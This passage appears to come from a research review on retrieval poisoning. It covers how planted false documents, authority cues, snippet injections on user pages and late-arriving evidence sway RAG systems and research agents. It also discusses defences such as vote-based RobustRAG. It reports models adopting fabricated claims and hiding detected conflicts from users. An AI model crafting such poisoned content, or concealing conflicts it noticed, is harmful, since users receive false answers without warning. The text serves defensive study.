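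The paper also tested the reverse case, with true documents in the minority. It combined 323 documents supporting the correct answer with false documents written by GPT-4, which made up 50%, 67% or 75% of the context. At 75% false, GPT-4o's output still contained the correct answer 79.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5's did 60.7% of the time. The majority rule would predict 0% for both. So a true passage in the minority can also prevail, and it seems to do so more easily than a false one. The models' prior knowledge probably helped. The false documents may also have given different wrong answers, so that no wrong answer had a majority.

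Chen and colleagues ran the test with the most correct documents. They kept one planted document per BioASQ question and always retrieved five documents, while raising the number of correct documents in the corpus from one to five by adding differently worded ones with the same information. They tested planted documents that targeted one fact and others that altered many facts at once.

| Success rate where retrieved | One correct document in the corpus | Five correct documents in the corpus |
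|---|---|---|
| Planted document aimed at one fact | 78.3% | 63.0% |
| Planted document altering many facts | 46.8% | 37.6% |

Success fell at every step between the two columns, and by about a fifth in both rows, so correct passages clearly help. But if four of them did reach the model with the planted one, the proportional rule would predict 20% success, far below the reported 63%. A judge model rather than string matching produced the 63%, but taken at face value, it is the strongest evidence that a single false document can outweigh several correct ones.

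Only five documents could be retrieved for each question, so the six that answered it could not all be included. The planted document was returned less often as the number of correct ones grew. The rates in the table leave out questions where it was missing, so its absence can't directly lower them, but the total number of false answers fell further than the rates suggest, from 593 in 1,000 to at most 477. The remaining questions were also those where the planted document matched best, which may have kept the rate up. The published measures track only the planted document, so they don't show how many correct documents were returned with it. There can have been at most four, and for many questions there may have been fewer.

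Two features of the test favoured the attacker. Chen and colleagues had revised each planted document repeatedly, using feedback from a model that read it side by side with the correct source, which in effect tuned the document to beat that source. When they started from a paraphrase of the source, the one-fact success rate dropped from 78% to 72%. The target was also a small model from 2024, and it may have known little about the specialised questions it was asked. The documents also worked on other models, with a success rate of 86% on Gemini 2.5 Flash when the corpus contained one correct source.

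In the same experiment, the one-fact success rate was already 78% with one planted document. Raising the number of planted documents to five, with the correct source unchanged, increased the rate by 12 points to 90%. Four extra correct documents lowered the success rate by 15 points.

In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test, the planted false answer still appeared in about half of the outputs when all the evidence for the true answer was present. This is weaker evidence than it looks that one false passage can outweigh several correct ones, because the planted passage states its answer outright, while the model had to combine more than one passage to reach the true answer.

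### What makes such a passage persuasive

Researchers have offered three explanations for why a single false passage sometimes outweighs several correct ones. The passage may give an explanation that covers every part of the question, show signs of authority, or give the model a reason to dismiss the rival answer.

*One Shot Dominance* tested the first two separately and together. The table gives GPT-4o's results with one planted document and, in brackets, how often the search step returned that document.

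| Question set | PoisonedRAG text | Complete explanation | Signs of authority | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 54% (100%) | 71% (99%) | 78% (99%) | 88% (98%) |
| MS MARCO | 25% (93%) | 54% (89%) | 47% (68%) | 84% (91%) |
| Natural Questions | 44% (97%) | 64% (93%) | 48% (65%) | 81% (94%) |

On Natural Questions, authority beat the complete explanation by roughly 74% to 69% among the questions where the search step retrieved the authority version. The order is the same for all six models on all three question sets. Across all questions in Natural Questions, the complete explanation leads by 16 points because the search step missed the authority version for about a third of them. A complete explanation therefore mainly helped the search step find a document, while signs of authority mainly helped the document persuade the model. This division isn't certain, because the authority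 version may have been retrieved mostly for questions where the genuine passages were poor, which would make it look more persuasive than it is.

The version with both features did best everywhere, but it joined two texts that each supported the target answer, so it was longer and made the false claim more than once. The paraphrase and table experiments showed that repetition can shift a model's answer without new evidence, and the ablation doesn't control for this. A fair comparison would need a document of the same length that repeated only one of the two kinds of content.

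The test against correct documents has a similar problem. Signs of authority raised GPT-4o's rate from 2.5% to 46.1% when 75% of the documents were correct. But the plain documents were encyclopedia text with one answer swapped, while the authoritative ones were also written with the question in mind, so some of the gain may come from answering the question more directly. The results for the guiding passages are consistent with this, since those passages carried no special authority and GPT-4o still scored 98 on Natural Questions with one of them as its only context.

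Completeness helps true passages as well. In the reverse test, restructuring the true documents into complete explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 60.7% to 75.7% when 75% of the documents were false, and GPT-4o's from 79.7% to 88.2%. People who write reliable reference pages could structure them the same way.

The ablation in *MIRAGE* also separates relevance from persuasion. A basic false document, written in the style of the correct source, succeeded 51% of the time when retrieved, about what the proportional rule predicts for one false document and one correct one. Changes meant to help the search step find the document raised this to 61%. Revising it for persuasiveness had a larger effect, raising the rate to 78%, though the document was retrieved slightly less often. The revision was open-ended and could have added authority, detail, directness or all three, so the result doesn't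 show which of them explains the increase.

Neither paper includes an ablation that isolates the third explanation, that the false passage gives the model a reason to dismiss the rival answer. The authority texts in *One Shot Dominance* included recent dates as well as institutional backing. A recent date implies that other documents, and the model's own knowledge, may be out of date, so part of the gain credited to authority could come from the text seeming newer.

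Chen and colleagues demonstrated how this might work in a more recent model. They added a false web page about a plane crash in Pennsylvania to the results that GPT-5 could consult. Reuters had reported five injured passengers. According to the false page, which cited official notices that don't exist, nobody on board was hurt but two pedestrians were. GPT-5 identified the conflict, favored the false page because of its apparent official sources, and suggested that the other reports might be early accounts. In a second demonstration, about US sanctions, GPT-5 cited the false page alongside genuine sources and included an invented legal basis in an otherwise ordinary answer. It could add the false claim to the information from the genuine sources without rejecting any of them.

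These are two chosen examples, so they don't show how often one false passage outweighs several correct ones. In the plane crash case, the model came up with its own reason for setting aside the true report, and the false page only had to look like the later and better-documented account. A proper test of that explanation would present the same false document with an old date, a recent date and no date, against the same correct passages each time.

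## How does what the model already believes shift the result?

When Weller and colleagues poisoned 100 articles per question, enough to reach nearly all the passages that FiD and ATLAS read, between 2.6% and 29.3% of the answers stayed correct. To find out why, they checked 20 of the TriviaQA questions that FiD still answered correctly. In 13, the correct answer appeared in none of the passages, so it must have come from FiD's training. These were mostly easy questions, such as which country Dubrovnik is in. In the other seven, the poisoning program had missed an alias of the correct answer. For a question about a dance craze named after a city in South Carolina, the program's answer list included "The Charleston" and "Charleston dance" but not plain "Charleston", so that word stayed in the text and FiD copied it.

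FiD kept 13.8% of its TriviaQA answers. If the 20 cases are typical, about 9 percentage points of that came from what FiD had learned in training and about 5 from incomplete poisoning. The 9-point figure probably understates how often FiD keeps an answer it has learned, because the test used questions it had answered correctly with passages supplied, and it may have been unable to answer many of them without those passages.

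The share of false passages needed to change a model's answer depends on how sure the model already was. Under the log-odds rule, with five passages that are each right 70% of the time, a reader with no initial preference switches to 1899 when three of them give it. A reader who starts out 90% sure of 1889 switches at four, and one who starts out 99% sure doesn't switch even at five. A curve averaged over many questions therefore depends on how many of them the model already had a firm answer to, and almost any model would look robust on a set full of questions like the one about Dubrovnik.

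### Passages that agree with the prior answer

Xie and colleagues found that models often preferred passages that agreed with their own answer, and called this confirmation bias. Given one passage supporting its prior answer and one opposing it, GPT-4 kept that answer on 65% of PopQA questions. ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, however, slightly favoured the opposing passage.

"Bias" may be the wrong word for GPT-4 keeping its answer 65% of the time when the passages were tied. By the log-odds standard, a reader who already leans towards one answer should keep it in a tie, so 65% is too low. However, GPT-4 had written the supporting passage itself to justify its answer, so the passage contained no new evidence. A careful reader who knew this would have counted only the opposing passage, but the prompt presented both as ordinary evidence.

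The effect grew with the popularity of the person, place or work in the question, measured by Wikipedia page views. On the most popular questions, GPT-4 kept its prior answer 80% of the time when given evidence on both sides. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern on PopQA when the passages contradicted the prior answer. Answers about obscure entities mostly followed the passages, while answers about well-known ones relied more on training. The likely reason is that popular entities appear more often in training text. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that altered passages were more persuasive about facts that never change than about facts that change regularly. This is surprising, since training text should be more consistent about facts that never change.

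A model can also drop its prior answer when no passage contradicts it. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a single irrelevant passage, the model gave its prior answer on only 9.8% of PopQA questions and chose "uncertain" on 72%. A similar effect may explain part of GPT-4o's losses in Yigit-Sert's run without planted passages.

### Right and wrong prior answers

Sticking to a prior answer helps a model only if that answer is right. Jin and colleagues tested the two cases separately, giving models three false passages when their prior answer was right and three true passages when it was wrong. The table shows how often four of the eight models kept their prior answer, as a percentage of the replies that followed either the prior answer or the passages.

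| Model | Natural Questions, right prior | Natural Questions, wrong prior | TriviaQA, right prior | TriviaQA, wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 9.8% | 2.8% | 17.9% | 8.5% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 13.1% | 12.9% | 19.1% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 8.5% | 17.5% | 16.2% | 18.4% |
| ChatGPT | 18.1% | 50.7% | 19.6% | 39.4% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that stronger models stick to their wrong answers more than their right ones, and compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. But only ChatGPT shows a large gap of this kind. On Natural Questions, six of the eight models kept right answers at least slightly more often than wrong ones.

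ChatGPT's gap may also have arisen because the false passages again addressed the question more directly than the true ones, or because some of its "wrong" prior answers were right. Without documents, only 25.8% of ChatGPT's replies on Natural Questions matched the reference answer exactly, although on average they contained 59.8% of its words. If Jin and colleagues sorted the prior answers by exact match, they would have counted many correct but wordy replies as wrong, and ChatGPT would have been right to keep them.

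### Confidence and implausible claims

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured models' confidence directly instead of inferring it from popularity. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, first without documents and then with one document in which they had altered the answer. For models whose output word probabilities were available, they measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer given without documents.

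Models adopted the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their own. Each 10-point rise in confidence lowered adoption by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject and model. Confidence had more effect when the prompt encouraged the model to use its judgement than when it required strict adherence to the document.

Wu and colleagues found that models also adopted a false claim less often the further it was from the truth. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and gave names slight, significant and comical changes (Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface). A passage that dates the Eiffel Tower to 1899 should mislead more models than one that dates it to 1989.

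A false answer can also clash with the rest of its passage. When Xie and colleagues replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the US capital and the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The models they tested followed false passages much more often when ChatGPT had written the whole passage to fit the false answer. Weller and colleagues used the same kind of word swap, so models might have answered correctly less often in their test if the false passages had been coherent.

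More recent tests support the effect of implausibility but suggest it has limits. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), models usually adopted the document's answer on every dataset except FaithEval, whose claims are openly counterfactual. GPT and Claude models kept their own answers most often. The documents misled models most on psychology questions, where models also pointed out the conflict least often, so a plausible falsehood is more likely to mislead a model and less likely to be flagged. *Task Matters* (2025) put supporting and contradicting passages in the same prompt. When passages were less plausible, models relied more on their own knowledge in tasks that needed only that knowledge. Plausibility made little difference in tasks that also required information from the passages.

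Wu and colleagues also tested whether other documents help a model keep a correct answer. With one altered document, GPT-4o adopted the false answer on 58% of the questions it had answered correctly without documents. When they added four similar documents, that share fell to 38%, and the share on which it kept its own answer rose from 36% to 54%. For Claude Opus, adoption fell only from 29% to 24%. Some of the added documents may have stated the true answer, so the test doesn't show whether dilution alone would have had this effect.

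### Do larger models move less?

Naphade reports that larger models change their answers less when they read documents. The measure, called plasticity, is the average absolute change in the probability of "yes" on GroupQA's contested questions:

plasticity = average of |P(yes, with documents) − P(yes, without documents)|

Across ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, tested on 100 questions, larger models tended to move less. The fitted curve is 0.180 × x^(−0.097), where x is the number of parameters in billions. It falls by about a third, from 0.18 at 1 billion parameters to about 0.12 at 70 billion. Size accounts for less than half of the variation between the ten models (R² = 0.472).

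Naphade also reports a much larger contrast, with a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. The Llama figure is about a sixteenth of what the curve predicts. Both numbers look like differences between averages, not average absolute changes, because they nearly match the rise in each model's average probability of "yes", which was 0.007 for Llama and 0.078 for DeepSeek (from 0.551 to 0.629). If half the probabilities rose by 0.2 and half fell by 0.2, the average wouldn't change, but the plasticity would be 0.2.

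Gemini's average probability barely moved, from 0.640 to 0.641, yet it had the highest flip rate in the main test, so a difference between averages can be misleading. The tenfold difference between Llama and DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence about the effect of model size, and the fitted curve supports only a modest effect. The flip rates don't follow size closely either, since Qwen3-32B changed fewer answers than the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

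The very small effect of step-by-step reasoning on GroupQA is also a change in an average, so individual answers could have moved in opposite directions.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models reason at length before they answer, which lets them compare the passages with what they know. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) switched this thinking mode on and off in two models, Qwen and Hunyuan. Without any added information, thinking raised accuracy by 9.9 points for Qwen and 13.0 for Hunyuan. With misleading information, the gain for Qwen shrank to 2 or 3 points, and thinking made Hunyuan less accurate when it received two misleading pieces. The models may have reasoned carefully but taken the misleading information as their starting point.

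*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more favourable result for DeepSeek-V3.2. It examined multi-document questions that the thinking version answered better than the ordinary one. In 38.4% of them, the ordinary version had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. This shows that reasoning can help with conflicts, but the analysis can't show the net benefit because it leaves out the cases where thinking made the answer worse.

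Models with built-in reasoning can still follow false documents. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested eight models, including some with built-in reasoning. In the condition it used as its behavioural anchor, every model followed the document in 95% to 99% of cases, and none gave the correct answer. The paper calls this compliance, so the rate may partly reflect how closely the models obeyed the prompt.

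A model may also detect a conflict without reporting it to the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, while Claude did the opposite. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning, so a user of the first three models could receive a false answer with no sign that the model had detected a conflict.

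### The cost of firmness

Wu and colleagues tested whether models keep a correct answer when given a false document, and whether they correct a wrong answer when given a true one. A model that never changed its answer would do the first but not the second.

| Model | Adopted a false answer from the document | Adopted a true answer from the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
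| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus adopted false answers from documents about half as often as GPT-4o but accepted true ones just as readily. Opus was better at telling when a document was wrong. It didn't know more of the answers, since the two models answered almost the same share of questions correctly without documents (46.3% and 46.7%). A model that resists false documents therefore isn't always worse at accepting corrections.

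Making an existing model firmer did have a cost. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's confidence in its answers with and without the document, ranked each against other answers of the same kind, and kept the answer with the higher rank. This cut adoption of false answers from 61% to 21%, but GPT-4o now kept a wrong prior answer against a true document 17% of the time, up from 4%. (These rates are double the published ones, which appear to count each error over both halves of the test.)

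Overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but that average gives false and true documents equal weight. The published figures imply that the correction gains about 40 right answers for every 100 false documents and loses about 12 for every 100 true ones. It would therefore help only if more than about 23% of such conflicts involved a false document. In an archive where nearly all the documents are right, the correction would make the answers worse.

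A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to which answers it should keep when a document disagrees. GPT-4o's average confidence was 85% on questions about names, of which it got 44.5% right, and only 50% on Olympic records, of which it got 63% right. A rule based on raw confidence would tend to keep its wrong answers about names and discard its correct answers about Olympic records. On recent news, GPT-4o had few correct answers to keep, since it got 8.8% of the questions right alone and 97.1% with an accurate document.

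The amount of disagreement between a model and a document doesn't show which of them is wrong either. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a common measure of this disagreement and found that it was the same whether or not the model was right. It also notes that methods that put the model's own knowledge first lose information from correct documents. It proposes setting an explicit starting probability that the context is reliable and using it to adjust the log-odds between the two answers. An operator could set that probability low for an open web search and high for a curated archive.

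## Does the share still matter when an agent runs its own searches?

Most of the systems described so far answered from one list of passages. A research agent may run dozens of searches, each on part of the question, and write its report from notes, so there is no single share of false passages.

Suppose an agent writing about the Eiffel Tower runs eight searches with ten results each, and a planted page that wrongly dates the tower to 1899 appears in two of them. The share of false passages is 10% in those two searches, zero in the other six and 2.5% over the whole run. If the agent condenses its reading into five notes and one of them gives 1899, the share is 20% when it starts writing. By then the page may no longer be in the prompt, and the note may not record who published it.

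### Zero to five planted documents

Zhu and colleagues, who found that search rank had little effect, also varied the number of planted documents. They used 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark for research agents. For each task, the model DeepSeek-V4 Pro invented a false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it. The researchers checked every conclusion against authoritative records and kept only the 5,933 documents that five models with search access all judged misleading.

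They then ran two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. Every query returned ten results from a pool of the planted documents and genuine pages. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it as its own. The judge model's labels matched human labels on 99.7% of 300 reports. Each rate below averages the six framework-model combinations and covers 600 reports.

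| Planted documents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean adoption rate | 0% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% |

The curve is nearly flat after the first document, and it doesn't rise steadily in any of the six combinations. The three models that ran the agents were among the five that had judged every document misleading, so they could identify the falsehoods when asked to, but they often missed them while researching something else.

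### Is one document enough?

The "one is enough" rule predicts a flat curve, but at 100%, not 60%. An appendix to the paper helps explain the gap. With up to three planted documents available, the agents' searches returned at least one in 549 of the 600 runs. The agent adopted the false claim in 366 of those runs, or two thirds. In the other third, it didn't endorse the claim even though it could have seen a false document.

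The small rise in adoption from one document to three may have come entirely from the search step. With three documents, agents saw the claim in 91.5% of runs. The paper doesn't report the figure for a single document, but if agents adopted the claim in two thirds of the runs where they saw it, regardless of the number of documents, a figure of 82% would account for the 54.7% adoption rate. This explanation is a guess, but it would mean that extra documents mainly raised the chance that agents found at least one.

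It is also unclear how many of the five documents an agent read. The numbers in the table are upper limits because a planted document appeared only if it matched a query, and the appendix reports only whether at least one appeared. The results could therefore be flat partly because some planted documents never reached the model.

The extra false documents that did reach the agent added little. The instructions for writing them required every document on a task to repeat the same false conclusion and figures, so a fifth document was in effect another copy. For example, one task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The planted answer is that Gaussian 23, supposedly a 2024 release of a chemistry program, has a keyword that solves the problem, improves accuracy by at least 17.3% and is already used by 92% of research groups in the field.

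The genuine pages may not have contained much contrary evidence either. Some may recommend other methods, but hardly any would state that the keyword doesn't exist. Zhu and colleagues counted a conclusion as false if authoritative evidence contradicted it or if it described something that could be shown not to exist, but they don't report how many tasks met each criterion. Nothing contradicts the first document when it describes an invented thing like the keyword, so the flat curve is better evidence that one document is enough than that it can outweigh several others.

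Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, responded differently, adopting the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document, 54% with three, and 50% to 56% with four or five. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on. Gemini may have missed a single file more easily than three, or it may have treated agreement between files as confirmation. Without a record of which files it read, we can't distinguish between these explanations.

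### A controlled count among ten results

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes some of this uncertainty with a test that counts the fabricated documents that appear among ten search results. Most of the study concerns groups of agents that exchange messages, keep private notes and publish articles on a simulated web. One agent, the fabricator, promotes a false claim, and the others accept it, reject it or remain uncertain.

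In such a group, agents that accept a false claim also publish articles supporting it, so the number of false documents depends partly on how many agents accept the claim. A high acceptance rate among agents that saw many false articles would therefore be little evidence that the articles persuaded them. The one-shot condition avoids this problem. The researchers added the fabricator's articles one at a time, ran a search after each addition and asked a model for a single answer, with no notes and no messages from other agents.

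The model accepted 88.1% of the claims when one of the ten documents was fabricated and at least 98.0% when five or more were. If the test covered all 540 claims in the study, the number the model did not accept fell from 64 to at most 11. So extra fabricated documents mattered here, but only for the few claims the model had not accepted with one.

The starting level is high mainly because of the claims. Each one says that an invented thing belongs to a larger group, for example that a Xiaomi wristband called the Smart Band Rowan was among the company's 2022 products. Yu and colleagues checked that none of the genuine background pages mentioned the invented thing. One fabricated document therefore makes up 10% of the retrieved documents, but usually 100% of those that contain an answer. The search also used the claim itself as its query, which favours an article written to state that claim.

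Acceptance also depends on the model. The one-shot test used only Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which accepted 4.1% of the claims when it had no documents. In the full simulation with every agent connected to every other, final acceptance ranged from 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96.0% for Qwen3-32B, with GPT-5.5 at 52.3%. A newer model would probably start well below 88%, leaving more room for later documents to have an effect.

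### When the false document arrives

Zhu and colleagues also kept the limit at three documents and varied when the documents entered the run. In one condition, the documents were in the first list of search results. In another, they could appear in any later search. In the third, the researchers added them to the final list just before the agent wrote its report.

| Documents enter | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Mean |
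|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| During later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Just before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

Adoption more than doubled between the first row and the last, although the agent could encounter at most three false documents in either. A share calculated over the whole run would not show this increase.

Part of the jump could be due to greater exposure, since the researchers added the late documents directly, whereas those in the middle condition appeared only if they matched a query. But exposure can't explain all of it. The agent adopted the claim in at least 85.5% of the runs that received late documents, compared with two thirds of the exposed runs in the main test.

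An agent that retrieves a false document early still has time to find better evidence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research challenged or displaced the false evidence in WebThinker, which splits a task into narrow queries, compresses what it reads into a memory and drafts the report section by section. DeerFlow passes the retrieved documents to its report writer more directly. WebThinker may have found reasons to doubt the early claim, or it may have dropped the claim while taking notes. Its rate of nearly 90% when the false evidence arrived just before writing makes the second explanation more likely, or at least shows that WebThinker had no dependable check at the end.

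Notes can also preserve a false claim. Zhu and colleagues inspected WebThinker runs that used DeepSeek-V4 Pro and found that the agent recalled false evidence from early searches and reused it when writing. This may be why WebThinker's adoption rate was highest with that model, at 60%.

### Publisher and style

The apparent publisher changed the results more than the number of documents did. Mean adoption across the six open combinations was 61.0% when the documents carried the name of a prestigious institution, 57.7% for a middling one and 46.2% for an obscure one. The gap was much larger for Gemini, with rates of 54%, 46% and 8%. The writing instructions kept the quality of the text the same and changed only the source's name, address and type.

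Documents written like research papers had the highest adoption rate, 61.0%, followed by blogs at 53.0%, news articles at 44.0% and social media posts at 37.5%. The posts are also much shorter. In the catalyst example, the paper version describes tests on 100 systems and a survey of 327 research groups, and the post leaves both out. Some of the papers' advantage may therefore come from how much evidence they appear to contain rather than from their format.

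### Searching more as a form of dilution

An agent can dilute a false page by continuing to search. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding one unreliable web page to the five genuine results of an agent's first search and adding nothing to later searches. Its 300 test cases cover five kinds of harm, including advertising, hidden commands and misinformation, which accounts for 60 of the cases.

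On the misinformation cases, GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer 96.7% of the time when it read the results of a single search, 90.6% when it could choose to search up to three times, and 77.2% in a deep-research framework. These rates are high partly because Dong and colleagues kept only cases on which a small model had already failed, and set the false claims after the models' training cutoffs so that the models had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

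They also forced GPT-4.1-mini to use a fixed number of searches. The table gives the unsafe answers for all five kinds of harm combined. The shares are calculated assuming that each search returns five new pages.

| Searches | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unreliable pages | 6.3% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| Unsafe answers, simple search tool | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Unsafe answers, deep-research framework | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

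Tripling the number of searches cut the share of unreliable pages by about two thirds, but it cut unsafe answers by only about a quarter. When the agent with the simple tool decided when to stop, its rate of unsafe answers stayed near 74% regardless of the search limit, because it often stopped after too few searches.

This benefit depends on the false page not coming back, but live searches can return the same page for several related questions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran 176 questions in 11 groups of related questions through three open research agents. In at least 10 of the groups, each agent retrieved at least one page from Reddit, YouTube or a similar site for more than one question. One agent retrieved the same product-comparison video for 11 different questions. Anyone who can comment on such a page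 can therefore put text into the results of many searches.

### Thirteen words on a popular page

Zhang and colleagues simulated this by adding about 13 words to the short extract a search engine shows for a page. One addition recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant in Austin that doesn't exist. They altered one page per group of questions, three pages, or every page from one section of a site, such as a subreddit. They recorded how often the agent received the altered text and, when it did, how often the report named the invented item.

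| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the text, one page altered | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Three pages altered | 66.1% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Whole section altered | 66.7% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
| Report named the item if received, one page altered | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Three pages altered | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
| Whole section altered | 61.0% | 56.9% | 23.1% |

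Altering more pages consistently raised the chance that an agent received the text, but once an agent had received it, altering more pages did not always lead to more mentions. OmniThink runs that received the text, for example, averaged fewer mentions of it when a whole section was altered than when a single page was.

The added text's share of the retrieved words was a poor guide to which agent would be misled. It was 3.1% for OmniThink and 0.1% for Co-STORM, yet Co-STORM named the invented item more often. Co-STORM puts every extract it receives into its knowledge base, and text cited in even one turn remains available for the final report. OmniThink selects only the three chunks most similar to each section's topic, which can leave the added text out. Still, when one page was altered, about half of Co-STORM's exposed reports didn't name the item, so a claim can also be in the knowledge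 base without appearing in the report.

In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 added words at the end. The added text made up about a tenth of an altered thread, compared with roughly a third of an altered extract. With three pages altered in both cases, mentions after exposure dropped by only 9 to 12 points, to 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink.

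These rates measure something milder than a model adopting a false answer. Sol Azteca appeared in a list of real restaurants, and nobody writing a genuine page had a reason to deny that it existed. The scoring also counted any mention of it, even if the model didn't recommend it.

### When agents write what other agents read

The share can also grow during a run if agents publish articles. In one of Yu and colleagues' simulations, an agent running on GPT-5.5 searched for the Smart Band Rowan and received three results, including the fabricator's article. The agent answered "uncertain" because the other two results described different Xiaomi bands and nothing independent confirmed the claim. In the next round, all three results described the band as real. The fabricator had written one, and two other agents that had accepted the claim had written the others. The agent then accepted the claim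 and published its own article.

The agent was right to ask for independent confirmation, but the confirmation it accepted came from the same source. Stopping the fabricator at that stage would have achieved little. When Yu and colleagues removed it halfway through runs with two small models, average acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds. The fabricator's articles remained searchable and the agents kept their notes, so the test doesn't show whether the articles or the notes sustained the belief.

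For Qwen3-8B, letting agents that believed the claim publish articles raised final acceptance only slightly, from 83.1% when only the fabricator could publish to 84.4%.

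## Up to what share do protective methods work?

Many protective methods let true passages outvote false ones, so they need most of the passages that state an answer to be true. This condition can fail when only 20% of the retrieved passages are false, if few of the others state an answer. Other methods rely on a source's record or on what the model learned in training. These can work at higher shares, but they have their own weaknesses.

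### One vote per passage

When all the passages share one prompt, a planted passage can change how the model treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method that prevents this by having the model answer the question from each passage alone, or reply "I don't know". A program then combines the answers. A planted passage can change only the one answer that the model bases on it, however authoritative or complete the passage seems.

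Suppose the model votes for the target answer on m planted passages, votes for the correct answer on c passages, and abstains on the rest. The target wins when m is greater than c and ties when m = c. The table applies this rule to ten passages.

| Votes for the truth (c) | Planted passages needed to win (m) | Share of all ten passages | Answer-bearing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 67% |
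| 2 | 3 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 4 | 40% | 57% |
| 4 | 5 | 50% | 56% |

Voting fails once more than half of the passages that give an answer are false. At that point, false passages can make up anywhere from 20% to 50% of all retrieved passages, depending on how many give no answer. If one passage gives 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, two give 1899 and seven discuss only its paint, voting selects 1899 by two votes to one, even though only 20% of the passages are false.

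An attacker may need fewer planted passages than the table suggests, because each one replaces another passage. If four of the original ten passages gave the correct year and three planted passages replaced three of those four, the false year would win by three votes to one with a planted share of 30%.

The model doesn't always abstain when it should, which can raise or lower the limit. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B irrelevant documents for TriviaQA questions. It replied "I don't know" 56% of the time, answered correctly 26% of the time, presumably from memory, and gave an unsupported wrong answer 19% of the time. Irrelevant passages may therefore add votes for the correct answer when the fact is well known, but are more likely to add wrong votes or none when it is obscure.

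### What the certificate guarantees

Xiang and colleagues can prove that, for some test questions, no set of up to m planted passages would make RobustRAG's answer wrong. For multiple-choice questions, they remove the m lowest-ranked of the ten genuine passages, since planted passages would displace them, and count the votes from the rest. If the correct answer leads the runner-up by more than m votes, the planted passages can't change the result.

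Suppose one of the ten retrieved passages is planted. If four of the nine genuine passages give 1889 and two give 1887, the lead of two votes is enough for a guarantee. With two planted passages and the same votes, there would be no guarantee, because the lead would not be greater than m, the number of planted passages.

The guarantee holds for up to a fixed number of planted passages, whatever their text or position, even if the attacker knows exactly how the method works. The calculation requires the genuine passages and the correct answer, so it measures performance on a test set, and a user can't use it to check whether a particular new answer is safe. Each passage counts separately, so one person who plants five pages gets five votes unless the system removes the copies first.

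Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on questions about recent news, with ten Google results for each. On the multiple-choice version, Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 81% correctly without an attack, and the method guaranteed a correct answer on 71% with one planted passage. With three planted, the guaranteed rate was still above 50%. With five, it must be zero, because the guarantee requires a lead of more than five votes and only five genuine passages remain.

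Free-text answers are harder to count as votes because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model answer again from the keywords alone. On the free-text news questions, this version answered 71% correctly without an attack, but was guaranteed to answer only 38% correctly with one planted passage. On Natural Questions, the figures were 61% and 26%.

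These guarantees describe the worst possible attack, and an ordinary one may do much less damage. When Xiang and colleagues planted a PoisonedRAG-style passage that repeated its false claim ten times, the defended system's accuracy on the news questions was 72%, about the same as without an attack. The attacker's target answer appeared in 15% of its outputs, compared with 80% for a system with no defence.

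The keyword version is weaker when few passages produce an answer. By default, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least 20% of the answers that aren't abstentions or in three answers, whichever is fewer, so one mention is enough when five or fewer passages produce an answer. The true and false years would then both stay on the list. Because the list doesn't include vote counts, the model would have to choose between them in some other way. Stricter thresholds improve the guarantee but also remove more correct keywords.

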